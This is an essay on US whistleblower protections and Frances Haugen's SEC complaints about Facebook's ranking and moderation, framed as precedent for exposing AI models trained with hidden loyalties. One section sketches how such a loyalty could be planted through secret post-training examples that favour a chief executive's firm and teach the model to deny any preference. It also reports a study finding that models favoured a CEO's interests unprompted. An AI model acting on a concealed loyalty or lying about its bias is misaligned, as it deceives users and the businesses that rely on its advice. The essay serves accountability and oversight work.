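# The Haugen and Zatko disclosures as precedents for exposing hidden manipulation of AI models

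## The legal routes for company insiders, and what a hidden model loyalty is

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave US authorities internal research on what the company's ranking algorithms did. In 2022 Peiter Zatko, a former head of security at Twitter, told the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Twitter had misled regulators about its security. Both companies were publicly traded at the time, and both insiders relied on laws that Congress had written mainly to address financial fraud and protect consumers.

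An AI developer could give a model a hidden loyalty by training it to favour a particular person or organisation and concealing this from users. Users would have trouble noticing, so the first honest person to learn of it may well be an employee, who would then face much the same choice of routes as Haugen and Zatko. The comparison is loose because only Haugen's case concerned the behaviour of an algorithm, while Zatko's concerned access, security and false assurances.

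US federal law has no general protection for private-sector employees who report wrongdoing. Instead, separate statutes each cover only a protected disclosure, which is a report on a listed subject, made to a listed recipient by someone who reasonably believes it. An employee who takes true and important information to the wrong recipient may have no protection against retaliation, meaning dismissal or other punishment for the report.

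### Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 806, which OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* reprints in full, forbids companies from firing, demoting, suspending, threatening or harassing an employee over a protected disclosure. It applies to companies that have securities registered under the Securities Exchange Act or must file reports under it, which are mainly listed companies. It also covers the subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts, credit-rating organisations, and the officers, contractors, subcontractors and agents of any of these. It does not cover a privately held company that does no contract or agency work for a listed one.

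SOX protects employees who report any of six things: mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud, securities fraud, a breach of any SEC rule, or a breach of any federal law on fraud against shareholders. The employee must reasonably believe that the conduct falls into one of these categories, but may turn out to be wrong. Harm alone is not on the list. A report that a product is bad for teenagers would therefore need to add something like "and we told investors that it isn't", which describes a possible securities fraud if the false statement is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The National Law Review wrote that SOX might cover a Facebook employee who had objected to the company's public misstatements, because disclosures that mislead investors about a company's risks can violate securities law. Haugen's complaints to the SEC all alleged that Facebook had misled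 investors.

Insiders may report to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, or to any member or committee of Congress. A report inside the company counts only if it goes to a supervisor or to a colleague with authority to investigate or stop misconduct.

An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days, from the event or from learning of it, to file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates. If the Secretary has not issued a final decision within 180 days of the filing, and the employee has not caused the delay in bad faith, the employee may bring a new case in federal district court and ask for a jury. An employee who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including lawyers' fees. The statute offers no reward for the information.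 An employment contract cannot waive these rights, and an advance agreement to settle these disputes by private arbitration is unenforceable.

Nobody can use this procedure anonymously, because OSHA has to examine what an employer did to a particular person. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a study by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, reports that 891 complaints under the more than 20 statutes OSHA enforces ended in the employee's favor in fiscal 2023. Of those, 868 were settled. In the other 23, OSHA itself found reasonable cause to believe that the employer had retaliated.

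The employee also has to prove a link between the report and the punishment, and Trevor Murray's case shows how long that can take. Murray was a research strategist at the bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports on commercial mortgage-backed securities reflected his own independent views. In December 2011 and January 2012 he told a supervisor that two people on the trading side were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS fired him about a month after the second conversation. A jury found for Murray, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in Manhattan, threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not required him to prove "retaliatory intent".

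The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in February 2024. According to the official summary in Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the employee must show that the protected report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Proof of hostility helps the employee, but the claim can succeed without it.

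This looked like a solid win for employees, but UBS had a second objection, to the trial judge's definition of a contributing factor as anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire. A year later, in the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of three judges agreed with the bank and vacated the verdict again. They held that the report must actually cause or help cause the firing. They gave the example of a company that takes legal advice on the risk of a lawsuit before it dismisses a whistleblower. The report has changed how the dismissal came about but may have played no part in the reason for it. The ruling meant that UBS did not have to pay the $903,300 verdict or $1.77 million in legal bills, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. According to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), the Supreme Court declined on November 24, 2025 to hear the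 case a second time, leaving Murray with no judgment in his favour nearly fourteen years after his dismissal.

The stricter definition applies in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Appeals courts elsewhere have used the looser wording, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where Facebook and Twitter both had their headquarters. The weight of those decisions is open to argument. The Second Circuit pointed out that only three of the cases Murray cited had interpreted SOX, and that none had considered whether the phrase belonged in a jury instruction.

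### Dodd-Frank: awards, secrecy and a trap of timing

The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, added financial awards for whistleblowers. If a person voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to an enforcement action with monetary sanctions of more than $1 million, the agency pays that person 10 to 30 percent of what it collects. According to GAO, the SEC had paid out more than $2.2 billion by the end of fiscal 2024, and 47 people received awards that year.

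According to Just Security, original information is information that the SEC had not come across by other means. The agency must review what it receives, but it decides whether to investigate. It may also share the material with the Justice Department, other agencies and state attorneys general.

Secrecy also attracts informants to the SEC. They can file anonymously through a lawyer, and the SEC does not name the people it pays or say which case an award came from. But a court or an administrative judge may require documents that identify the informant, and the SEC can hardly pursue an employer for retaliating against someone without identifying them.

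Dodd-Frank also has its own remedy against retaliation, which is more generous than the one in SOX. The employee can sue the employer for double back pay with interest, reinstatement and legal costs, but only if they have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, said the company fired him in 2014 shortly after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. He had not gone to the SEC, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him in *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018). According to the ABA Journal, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned from the text of Dodd-Frank, which limits the remedy to whistleblowers and defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC.

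According to the law firm Morrison & Foerster, the ruling denies Dodd-Frank protection to anyone who had reported only internally when the retaliation happened, which is the situation in most whistleblower reports. An employee who tells her manager on Monday, loses her job on Tuesday and writes to the SEC on Wednesday may have a claim under SOX, but she has none under Dodd-Frank for Monday's report. The decision therefore gives employees a reason to go to the SEC before, or at the same time as, they raise a problem at work, although companies would have liked the law to encourage internal reporting.

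The SEC can also act against retaliation itself by seeking penalties and court orders, but it cannot reverse a firing. It brought five retaliation cases between the programme's start in 2011 and November 2024.

### Confidentiality agreements and the press

Most people with access to a company's internal research have signed an agreement not to share it. Under SEC Rule 21F-17, nobody may impede a person from communicating directly with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce such an agreement. The rule covers only communication with the SEC. The wording of an agreement can itself violate the rule, so the SEC can act before an employer has punished anyone.

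The SEC has used this protection more visibly than any of the others here. GAO counts 32 enforcement actions over attempts to impede reporting up to November 2024, compared with the five for retaliation. Eleven of the 32 came in fiscal 2024, a record, and the largest penalty was $18 million. But employees may not know any of this. Specialists told GAO that broadly worded agreements deter people even when no court would enforce them, because the people who sign them can't tell whether they are enforceable without paying a lawyer.

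Neither Rule 21F-17 nor SOX protects someone who talks to a journalist. Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides were auditors at Boeing, in the group that checked the company's computer systems for SOX compliance. In April 2007 a reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* contacted them about that compliance, and both eventually gave the paper company information. Boeing traced the leak and dismissed them. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, they argued that Section 806 of SOX protects an employee who causes information to be provided to Congress or a federal agency, and that a newspaper story may do this.

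The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument in 2011. In *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, Circuit Judge Silverman wrote that the statute protects only disclosures to the three kinds of recipient it lists: "Leaks to the media are not protected." An insider who sends the same file to the SEC and to a newspaper is therefore protected only for the disclosure to the SEC. Under *Murray*, an employer who can prove that it would have fired her for the leak alone has a complete defence.

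### The Federal Trade Commission

While the SEC protects investors, the FTC protects consumers under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that would affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive. Section 5 also applies to companies without public shareholders, so the FTC can act against private firms that SOX does not cover. Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents whistleblowers, notes that the United States has no comprehensive law on privacy and data security, so much of the enforcement in technology relies on this general ban.

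Most FTC cases of this kind end in a consent order. The staff investigates and drafts a complaint, and the company agrees to terms, usually without admitting fault. The Commission then votes, invites public comment and makes the order final. The terms typically forbid the company to repeat the misrepresentation. They often also require it to run a compliance programme and pay for outside assessments, commonly for 20 years.

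A first deception under section 5 does not normally carry a civil penalty, but breaching a final FTC order carries one for each violation, and each day of a continuing failure can count as a separate violation. Twitter had been under such an order since 2011, which is why Zatko's allegations about its security went to the FTC as well as the SEC.

For the informant, though, this is the weakest of the federal routes. GAO found in March 2026 that the FTC had no statutory authority to pay awards or protect informants from retaliation, and that OSHA could not take up complaints of retaliation over disclosures to the FTC. The FTC accepts anonymous and confidential reports but warns that a confidential informant's name may come out in enforcement proceedings. FTC officials added that some retaliation might itself violate the laws they enforce, and that they could refer an extreme case to prosecutors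 as obstruction of justice, but neither possibility gives an employee a legal claim of her own.

Representatives Jan Schakowsky and Lori Trahan, who requested GAO's study, have tried to close this gap. *FTC Whistleblower Award Program Bill Introduced With Plans for Reintroduction Next Session* (Nguyen, 2024) reported that they had reintroduced an FTC Whistleblower Act on November 15, 2024, and that Schakowsky's office planned to bring it back in the next Congress. When an earlier version was introduced, Siri Nelson of the National Whistleblower Center, a supporter, told Whistleblower Network News that the programme would fail without a guaranteed minimum award. According to GAO's findings, no such programme was in force by March 2026, and no report of a change since then has surfaced.

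The gap is perhaps a little narrower than GAO's summary suggests. Section 806 protects disclosures to "a Federal regulatory or law enforcement agency" without limiting which one. On that wording, an employee of a listed company who tells the FTC about suspected wire fraud, or about a fraud on shareholders, has made a protected disclosure under SOX. FTC officials made a narrower point to GAO, that OSHA's statutes give no specific protection to the people who typically bring information to the FTC. Those people typically complain that a company deceived its customers, which is not one of the six subjects unless it also amounts to one of the listed frauds.

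State law fills some of the gaps. GAO cites a congressional survey that found anti-retaliation laws in all 50 states, though their scope varies widely. California's is among the more useful. According to the National Law Review, it protects employees who tell a government agency or someone in authority at work about what they reasonably believe to be a violation of any state or federal law. A report to the FTC about deceived customers would seem to qualify.

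Confidentiality agreements cause more trouble at the FTC than at the SEC. FTC staff have said that contracts which impede the agency's investigations are contrary to public policy and unenforceable, but the FTC has no equivalent of the SEC's Rule 21F-17 that would let it punish a company for writing one. Officials told GAO that some people won't talk to the agency because they have signed such an agreement. Others first warn the company under investigation, as their contract requires, which gives the company time to prepare its answers.

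### Congress

Section 806 covers information given to any member or committee of Congress. Its wording does not distinguish between witnesses who volunteer and those who answer a subpoena, so both are protected if the subject is one the statute lists. A witness who tells a committee about even a serious danger to the public has no claim under SOX if the danger involves no fraud.

Congress adds publicity. The SEC keeps what informants tell it confidential and may say nothing publicly for years, while a congressional committee can put a witness under oath on live television, publish the documents and call the chief executive to answer them. A committee cannot fine the company or give the witness her job back. A witness who has spoken only to a committee, and not reported to the SEC, does not qualify for Dodd-Frank's double back pay.

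A subpoena legally compels a witness to speak, which gives a former employer a much weaker case for enforcing a confidentiality agreement against her. But the SEC pays awards only for information that people provide voluntarily, and under its rules, information may not count as voluntary if congressional investigators have already asked her about the same subject. An insider who hopes for an award is better off filing with the SEC before anyone in Congress asks her about it.

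### What a hidden loyalty is

A hidden loyalty is a disposition to favour a particular person or organisation that is trained into an AI model and concealed from its users. Suppose a developer sells an assistant that businesses use to compare suppliers' bids. During post-training, the later stage of training in which examples and feedback shape a model's behaviour, someone secretly adds examples in which two bids are close and the assistant recommends the one from a firm owned by the developer's chief executive. Each example gives a respectable reason, such as faster delivery. Other examples teach the assistant to tell customers who ask that it has no preference among suppliers. A buyer who checks any single recommendation will find it sensible. The favouritism appears only across hundreds of close decisions, and no single customer sees enough of them to notice it.

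None of the statutes above mentions anything like a hidden loyalty, but they would cover one through the developer's statements. A claim to customers that the assistant was impartial would be a matter for the FTC. Statements to investors would be a matter for the SEC and, at a listed company, would also fall under SOX.

Bias towards someone in authority can also arise without anybody planting it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) ran 5,757 trials in which eight leading AI models recommended investments for a fictional company, with costs up front and returns later. The models tended to make choices that served the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to, without being told to. A customer looking only at outputs might not be able to tell this from a planted loyalty. The evidence that distinguishes them is in the training data, the instructions to staff and the messages between them,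 which an employee can see and a customer cannot. A planted loyalty involves somebody's decision to plant it, but if the bias arose unplanned, an insider may have only a defect to expose, at least until the company learns of the defect and denies it.

Facebook used engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how likely users are to react to, comment on or share them. According to Just Security, Haugen's complaint alleged that Facebook had told investors its 2018 version would bring friends and family closer, while internal research found that it helped outrage and misinformation spread. If so, the company misdescribed the effects of its system. But it had announced the change and given a reason for it, and the algorithm promoted whatever drew a reaction, no matter who had posted it. A hidden loyalty is different because the aim is secret. That makes the deception starker if someone can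 prove it, but probably also harder to prove, because a company has ordinary commercial reasons to study and record its ranking system's side effects and few reasons to keep a memo about whom its model secretly serves.

Zatko's subject, weak security, is less closely related to hidden loyalty. It concerns who can get into a system and what they can take or change, and a badly guarded product may still do exactly what its maker claims. The two problems overlap when too many employees can alter a model's training data and nobody keeps a log, because one of them could plant a loyalty that the company's leadership knows nothing about. The company would then be honestly mistaken in saying that its model is impartial, but its claim to control access to its training systems would be false.

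## Haugen's SEC complaints about Facebook's algorithms

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019. She had been a product manager since 2006, mostly working on search and recommendation systems at Google, Pinterest and Yelp. In her written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she explained that someone close to her had become radicalised online and that she wanted to help make Facebook less toxic. She led product work on civic misinformation in the Civic Integrity group, which dealt with elections and political manipulation, and later moved to counter-espionage.

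Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity after the US election of November 2020 and spread its staff across other teams. Haugen later testified that this was when she realised the company needed outside help. According to Snopes (2021), she told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that sometime in 2021 she decided to take out enough documents "that no one can question that this is real". She contacted Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit law group, that spring and left Facebook in May.

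Before leaving Facebook, Haugen secretly copied tens of thousands of internal documents, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. They included research reports, employees' online discussions and drafts of presentations to senior management. She gave material to the SEC and to the *Wall Street Journal*. The *Journal* began its series "The Facebook Files" on September 13, 2021, according to *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2021), from one of the investor lawsuits that followed. On October 3 she revealed her name on *60 Minutes*. By then her lawyers had filed at least eight complaints with the SEC on behalf of an "anonymous client". CBS got copies from a source in Congress and published them. On October 5 she testified before a Senate subcommittee.

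The documents reached the public more slowly. Her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies, which a consortium of 17 American news organisations then obtained. CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed* drew on more than ten thousand pages. On October 22 another former member of Facebook's integrity staff filed a separate complaint. Whistleblower Network News reported that it also accused the company of putting growth ahead of fighting hate speech and misinformation. In February 2022 Haugen's lawyers filed two more complaints, about climate change and covid-19.

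### How a complaint works

The SEC polices what companies tell investors, so Haugen's lawyers compared Facebook's public statements with internal records that contradicted them, and explained why the contradictions would have mattered to investors.

The five-page complaint about teenagers, for example, disputed what Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress in March 2021, that he did not believe the company's platforms harmed children. The lawyers cited Facebook's own research on teenage girls who used Instagram, which Facebook owns. Of these girls, 13.5 percent said Instagram made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse, and 17 percent said it made eating problems worse. Company researchers had written, "We make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls." According to Just Security, the lawyers argued that this mattered to investors because families who learned of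 it might leave, which would reduce advertising revenue. They also argued that some people would refuse on principle to own the shares and that others would fear stricter regulation.

An Instagram spokesperson replied that the same research favoured the company, because on 11 of 12 well-being issues, teenage girls who struggled with the issue said that Instagram made it better rather than worse. Both accounts can be true. If 17 percent of girls say that Instagram made a problem worse and 25 percent say that it helped, the company can report a net benefit and the lawyers can report harm to one girl in six. The figures are self-reports, so they can't establish that Instagram caused the change. But Zuckerberg had said that he did not believe there was harm, not that there was a net benefit. His own staff had told the company that a sizeable minority of girls reported harm.

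Haugen's lawyers counted more than SEC filings as statements to investors. They also cited "testimony to Congress, online statements and media stories", reasoning that investors hear these too. This gave them far more statements to cite, because Zuckerberg talks about hate speech and teenagers mostly to politicians and reporters. It also weakened the link between the statements and anyone's decision to buy shares.

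Four more of the complaints concern what Facebook knew about violence, crime and its own audience:

- **The 2020 election and the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021.** Facebook researchers set up test accounts that followed verified conservative pages, such as those of Fox News and Donald Trump. The recommendations turned polarising within a day and included conspiracy pages after two. Facebook replied with a list of removals, among them tens of thousands of QAnon pages, groups and accounts, and said that responsibility lay with the people who broke the law. That leaves the recommendations unexplained.
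- **Ethnic violence abroad.** Staff wrote that Facebook lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers, the software that flags suspect posts, so that much anti-Muslim incitement in those languages went unnoticed. Facebook said it had "invested heavily in people and technology".
- **Human trafficking.** In October 2019 company investigators described traffickers who used Facebook's products to recruit and exploit domestic workers. Asked about trafficking in the Senate, Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, pointed to the company's policies against sex trafficking.
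- **The number of users.** Facebook had underplayed, the lawyers said, how many accounts belonged to people who already had one, and so overcharged advertisers who paid to reach individuals.

The other three concern the ranking metric, the treatment of prominent users and the removal of hate speech. They bear most directly on whether a company described its own system honestly.

### The "meaningful social interactions" complaint

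In 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would stop prioritising time spent on the site when choosing what to show people, and would instead favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Despite its name, MSI counted interactions rather than assessing their quality. According to Just Security, it covered every interaction in which one user acted on something another had started, such as liking a friend's reshared post or replying to someone's comment on a public page.

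This was a form of engagement-based ranking. A simplified version estimates how likely a user is to react to a post in each possible way, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results:

score of a post = sum of (weight of each reaction × predicted probability of that reaction)

The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed, so the weights strongly affect what users see. According to press reports on the leaked documents, for three years Facebook gave an emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Suppose a user has a 20 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photograph and a 10 percent chance of giving an angry face to a rumour about a school closure. With a like weighted at 1, the photograph scores 0.2 and the rumour 0.5. The rumour ranks higher although the user is half as likely to react to it, and its score doesn't depend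 on whether it is true. Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry face to zero.

Facebook told investors, the press and Congress that the change would focus the service on friends and family and make people happier. In its 2021 investor documents, it also said that it favoured posts from users' friends and relatives in order "to try to minimize" divisive content, and that it had reduced clickbait and would keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting.

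Facebook's own researchers wrote that the new ranking made outrage and misinformation more likely to go viral. Publishers noticed which posts got wider distribution and produced more like them, which reinforced the problem. In one internal report, staff found that the more negative comments a post drew, the more traffic its link was likely to get. This is a correlation, and alarming news might attract both readers and angry comments under any ranking system, but the ranking metric counted angry comments in a post's favour.

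Political parties in the European Union had also complained to Facebook that the 2018 change had pushed them into negative messages and then into more extreme policy positions. One Polish party reported that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 percent negative to keep its audience. Parties have an obvious motive to blame an algorithm for their own conduct, but the complaint gave Facebook a specific outside warning that agreed with what its researchers were finding. For a securities case, that warning matters more than whether the Polish figure was exact.

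Facebook's own teams also projected that removing the metric would reduce misinformation by 30 to 50 percent. According to Just Security, the company declined to remove it and rejected the research team's other recommendations for limiting the spread of misinformation and hate speech. Internal documents recorded repeated concerns that communications and policy staff blocked changes that might "harm powerful political actors".

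The lawyers needed to show what Facebook had reason to believe when it told investors in 2021 that it was trying to minimise divisive content. The forecast of 30 to 50 percent from the company's own staff is good evidence of that, even if it proved wrong, as forecasts about complicated systems often do.

Lena Pietsch, Facebook's director of policy communications, answered that polarisation in the United States had been growing for decades before social media existed, and was falling in some countries where use of Facebook had risen. This is a fair objection to anyone who blames Facebook for the state of American politics. But in the complaint about the metric, Haugen claimed more narrowly that the ranking favoured divisive posts and that Facebook knew it, and national trends in polarisation are little evidence either way. Pietsch also said that if any research had identified an exact solution,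 the industry and governments would have solved these problems long ago. Facebook's internal teams had proposed a partial solution, but it would have reduced engagement, which the company was apparently unwilling to accept.

The wording of the investor documents poses a harder problem for the lawyers. The phrase "to try to minimize" describes a purpose, and Facebook may well have hoped in 2018 that the metric would bring friends closer, even if the result was different. The case therefore has to rest on omission, because by 2021 Facebook had years of research on the metric's actual effect but told investors only about the aim.

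### Cross-check: secret exemptions for prominent accounts

Facebook's published rules applied to everybody. Zuckerberg and others said repeatedly that the company made no exceptions for politicians and removed content that broke its rules "regardless of who posted it". But Facebook ran a programme called cross-check, or XCheck, which covered nearly a million people, pages and other entities. Posts from these accounts were supposed to go to a further review instead of being moderated in the usual way, and many of the accounts were exempt from enforcement altogether.

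In a 2020 internal report on the programme, Facebook noted that it reviewed less than 10 percent of the content concerned and told staff that, for a select few, "we are not enforcing our policies and standards". In one case a prominent user posted intimate images of a woman without her consent, and people viewed them 56 million times before Facebook took them down.

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, had told the *Wall Street Journal* that cross-check was an extra step to help the company apply its rules accurately to content that needed more understanding. That is a sensible reason for such a programme, because mistakenly deleting a president's post or a newspaper's page does more damage than most mistakes. But if staff never carried out the extra step for over 90 percent of the content, the programme in practice exempted that content from the rules.

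Of Haugen's complaints, the one about cross-check most resembles the exposure of a hidden loyalty. Facebook gave particular people better treatment while telling the public that it treated everyone alike. But cross-check was an enforcement policy run from a list, and an employee could find the list and the report about it. A developer that trained the same favouritism into a model might leave no such list for an employee to copy.

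### Two percentages for hate speech

The hate-speech complaint contrasted Facebook's claim that it proactively removed over 90 percent of the hate speech it identified with its staff's estimate that it acted on only 3 to 5 percent. One internal study put the figure at about 2 percent, and another document described "less than 5%" as an optimistic estimate.

Both numbers can be true because they are fractions of different totals. Suppose users post 10,000 hateful messages. Facebook removes 400 of them, or 4 percent, and its software found 376 of those 400, or 94 percent, before any user reported them. The higher figure measures how little Facebook relies on users to report the hate speech it removes, while the lower one measures how much of all hate speech it removes. Facebook could raise the higher figure by ignoring more of its users' reports.

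Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, replied with a third measure, prevalence, which is the share of all views that go to hateful posts. He said it was 0.05 percent, or about five views in every 10,000, and had fallen by about half over three quarters. Of the three measures, prevalence is probably the best for judging how often an ordinary user sees hate speech. But it does not rebut the internal estimate, because Facebook is so large that even a tiny share of views can mean that many hateful posts had not been removed.

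Whether Facebook misled anyone depends on its exact wording. Kang (2021), in *Facebook Faces a Public Relations Crisis. What About a Legal One?*, reported Zuckerberg as testifying that the company had removed more than 90 percent of the hate speech it found. In Just Security's summary of the complaint, he said Facebook removed some 94 percent of hate speech, without limiting the claim to what the company found. Listeners easily drop that qualification. Cullen's *Like. Share. Repost. Harm?*, a law-review article sympathetic to Haugen, said Facebook had reported removing over 90 percent of hate speech. If a legally trained reader understood the claim that way, many investors probably did too.

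Before Facebook's 2021 annual meeting, shareholders proposed a review of how the company was handling false and divisive content, arguing that hate speech on the platform had damaged the brand. Facebook opposed the review as unnecessary, citing among its reasons the high rate at which it found hate speech proactively. It had therefore used the flattering percentage to persuade its own shareholders that no review was needed, which ties the figure to investors much more closely than a remark in a congressional hearing does.

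### Were these policy disputes dressed up as fraud?

Howard Fischer, a former SEC trial lawyer, read redacted copies of the complaints and doubted that they described securities fraud. In *Facebook whistleblower claims may not amount to securities fraud*, he granted that Facebook's conduct might be bad for society, but argued that the company had mostly told the public it was making serious efforts and had never guaranteed that they would succeed. He contrasted this with Volkswagen, which hid a scheme to cheat on emissions tests. In his view, employees who think their company should do more about misinformation disagree with management, and the securities laws do not exist to settle that disagreement.

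Fischer also doubted that investors would care. He called it speculative to predict, as the complaints did, that users would leave and revenue would fall if the truth came out. He saw nothing strange in the charge that Facebook put profit first, since investors generally want that. Kang reported that the SEC would have to show that executives meant to hide problems or lie about them. Donald Langevoort, a securities-law professor at Georgetown, told her that the hard part would be proving that Facebook's statements were misrepresentations rather than opinion or "puffery", the vague boasting that courts don't expect anyone to rely on.

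Stone said Facebook's SEC filings already contained extensive disclosures about user engagement, duplicate accounts and people who use the platform to harm others. This is a serious defence where the filings disclose the same problems as Haugen's complaints. But an investor who reads a general warning that some people misuse a platform does not learn that the ranking system favours what those people post, or that the company exempts some of them from its rules.

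The objection weakens some complaints much more than others. Zuckerberg's statement that he did not believe Facebook harmed children was an opinion, and the SEC would have had to prove he did not hold it. The investor documents on the ranking metric described only an aim. But the claim that rules applied regardless of who posted was a statement of fact, and it was false if the internal report was accurate. Fischer said a case would need proof that Facebook had recognised internally that its efforts were inadequate. The cross-check report and the staff estimates on hate speech come fairly close to that, but they don't show that Zuckerberg or anyone else who spoke for the company had read them. Without evidence that they had, intent is hard to establish.

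On whether investors cared, Fischer seems to me too sceptical.

The shareholders who proposed the 2021 review had raised concerns about hate speech before Haugen was publicly known. After her disclosures, the New York State Comptroller's Office joined other investors in a motion to strip Zuckerberg of his controlling vote. Facebook's share price fell by roughly 5 percent in the weeks after the first stories, but this is weak evidence that investors were reacting to the disclosures, because the company's services also went down for more than five hours on October 4. The SEC had already treated harm to users as a matter for investors in 2019, when Facebook paid it $100 million to settle accusations that the company had failed to inform investors about a data privacy breach.

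Fischer told Kang that the most promising complaint was the one about user numbers, which has the least to do with algorithms. Advertisers pay according to how many people they reach, so a false count directly affects revenue. Facebook had publicly estimated that people with more than one account made up 5 to 10 percent of its monthly users. Internally, it examined 5,000 new accounts and found that existing users had created 32 to 56 percent of them. These percentages are not directly comparable, because new accounts are not a representative sample of all accounts. The trafficking complaint also involved a financial risk. Apple had threatened to remove Facebook and Instagram from its App Store over the problem, and the lawyers said that Facebook never told investors about the issue.

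The SEC's lawyers may thus be more interested in a spreadsheet of duplicate accounts than in an insider's evidence about an algorithm. The complaints also rested on what Whistleblower Network News called a "novel legal theory". Kevin Haeberle, a law professor at William & Mary, told Kang that there was a political movement to use securities law more broadly than its traditional concern with false balance sheets. A developer that planted a loyalty in its model and then denied it would be closer to Fischer's Volkswagen example than Facebook was, so his objection about honest efforts would apply less, but the insider would still have to show that investors cared.

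The two complaints of February 2022 fixed one weakness of the earlier ones. The Washington Post's *Frances Haugen's lawyers accuse Facebook of misleading investors about covid and climate* (2022) reports that the lawyers relied partly on earnings calls, in which executives speak directly to investors and analysts. On those calls, executives had committed to fighting the "global crisis" of climate change. The other complaint contrasted their public claims about removing covid misinformation with internal messages about vaccine hesitancy in comments. It also cited an internal survey in which, Gizmodo reported, about one in three US users said they had seen misleading content about the virus and voting.

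An investigation that began before Haugen went public later gave the covid complaint some support. In June 2021, the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia (2024) began examining what Facebook, which renamed itself Meta later that year, told consumers about its efforts against covid misinformation. It concluded that the company "did not live up to these assurances". This finding concerned consumers and did not settle whether the company had misled investors in a way that securities law recognises.

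### What the Senate testimony added

The complaints had to stay close to particular false statements, but in the Senate Haugen could explain how she thought the system worked and what Congress should do about it. The Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), shows that she repeatedly discussed engagement-based ranking. She said the ranking favours posts that provoke an extreme reaction because they are more likely to get a click, a comment or a reshare. She added that these reactions also keep people posting, and that Facebook had confirmed, by experimenting on people who write posts, that they produce more when they get more likes and comments. By her account, the company therefore chose what to put in one person's feed partly to encourage that person's friends to post more.

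She also disputed Facebook's main technical defence, that artificial intelligence would catch the harmful posts its ranking promoted. She said Facebook's own research had found that the software could not adequately identify dangerous content, and the hate-speech estimates in the complaints fit this claim. She wanted changes to the ranking itself because, if the software misses most of what breaks the rules, better moderation can't make up for a ranking system that keeps spreading it. One of her suggestions was to make people click on a link before they could share it.

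Some of Haugen's testimony concerned decisions that users could not have seen. Before the 2020 election, Facebook changed its settings to slow the spread of posts. Afterwards it restored the old settings because, she said, it wanted the growth back, and on January 6 it had to reinstate the safeguards in a hurry. Facebook said it had removed the safeguards because they had implications for free speech. Haugen also told senators that Facebook had tested Instagram's algorithms and confirmed that they could lead a user from harmless topics, such as healthy recipes, to content that promotes anorexia.

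Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked whether Zuckerberg was in effect the "algorithm designer-in-chief". Haugen replied that responsibility ended with Zuckerberg because he held over 55 percent of the voting shares, but that he had built an organisation in which "the metrics make the decision". She did not think that Facebook had ever set out to build a destructive platform. This fits the ranking complaint, in which a target chosen for commercial reasons had effects that the company then tolerated. Fischer cited similar remarks from her television interview as a sign that there had been no deliberate deception.

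Haugen's account of staffing suggests another way a company can avoid learning uncomfortable facts. Her counter-espionage team could handle only a third of the cases it knew about, and its members expected even a basic detector to find many more, so teams in that position had little reason to build one. An insider at such a company may find no damning report to copy because nobody wanted to commission one.

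When senators asked Haugen about data retention or the profits from teenage users, she told them she had not worked directly on those subjects. Facebook's executives said that she was no expert on much of what she discussed, and that millions of other documents could counter the ones she took. The second objection has some merit, because anyone who copies files to prove a case will tend to pick the damaging ones. But only Facebook could supply the missing context, and it had released just two of the disputed studies before Davis testified on September 30.

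Haugen's testimony went furthest beyond the filings when she described that imbalance. Independent researchers can download Google's search results and study them, she said, but only Facebook knows how it assembles each person's feed. She compared its regulators to a transport department that can watch cars on the highway but isn't allowed to crash-test them. She asked Congress to give outside researchers full access to the company's data, and argued against breaking the company up, saying the smaller companies would have the same problems. Blumenthal urged both the SEC and the FTC to investigate, though of the two, Haugen had so far taken her documents only to the SEC.

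## What protected Haugen, and what her disclosures led to

Haugen filed with the SEC on the advice of her lawyer, John Tye, who had been a whistleblower himself. In 2014, as head of the State Department's internet freedom section, he reported through official channels that the National Security Agency was using a legal loophole to collect Americans' communications without a warrant. Three years later he co-founded Whistleblower Aid, which does not charge its clients. He explained his reasoning to the journalist Julia Angwin in The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021), published four days after Haugen's Senate testimony.

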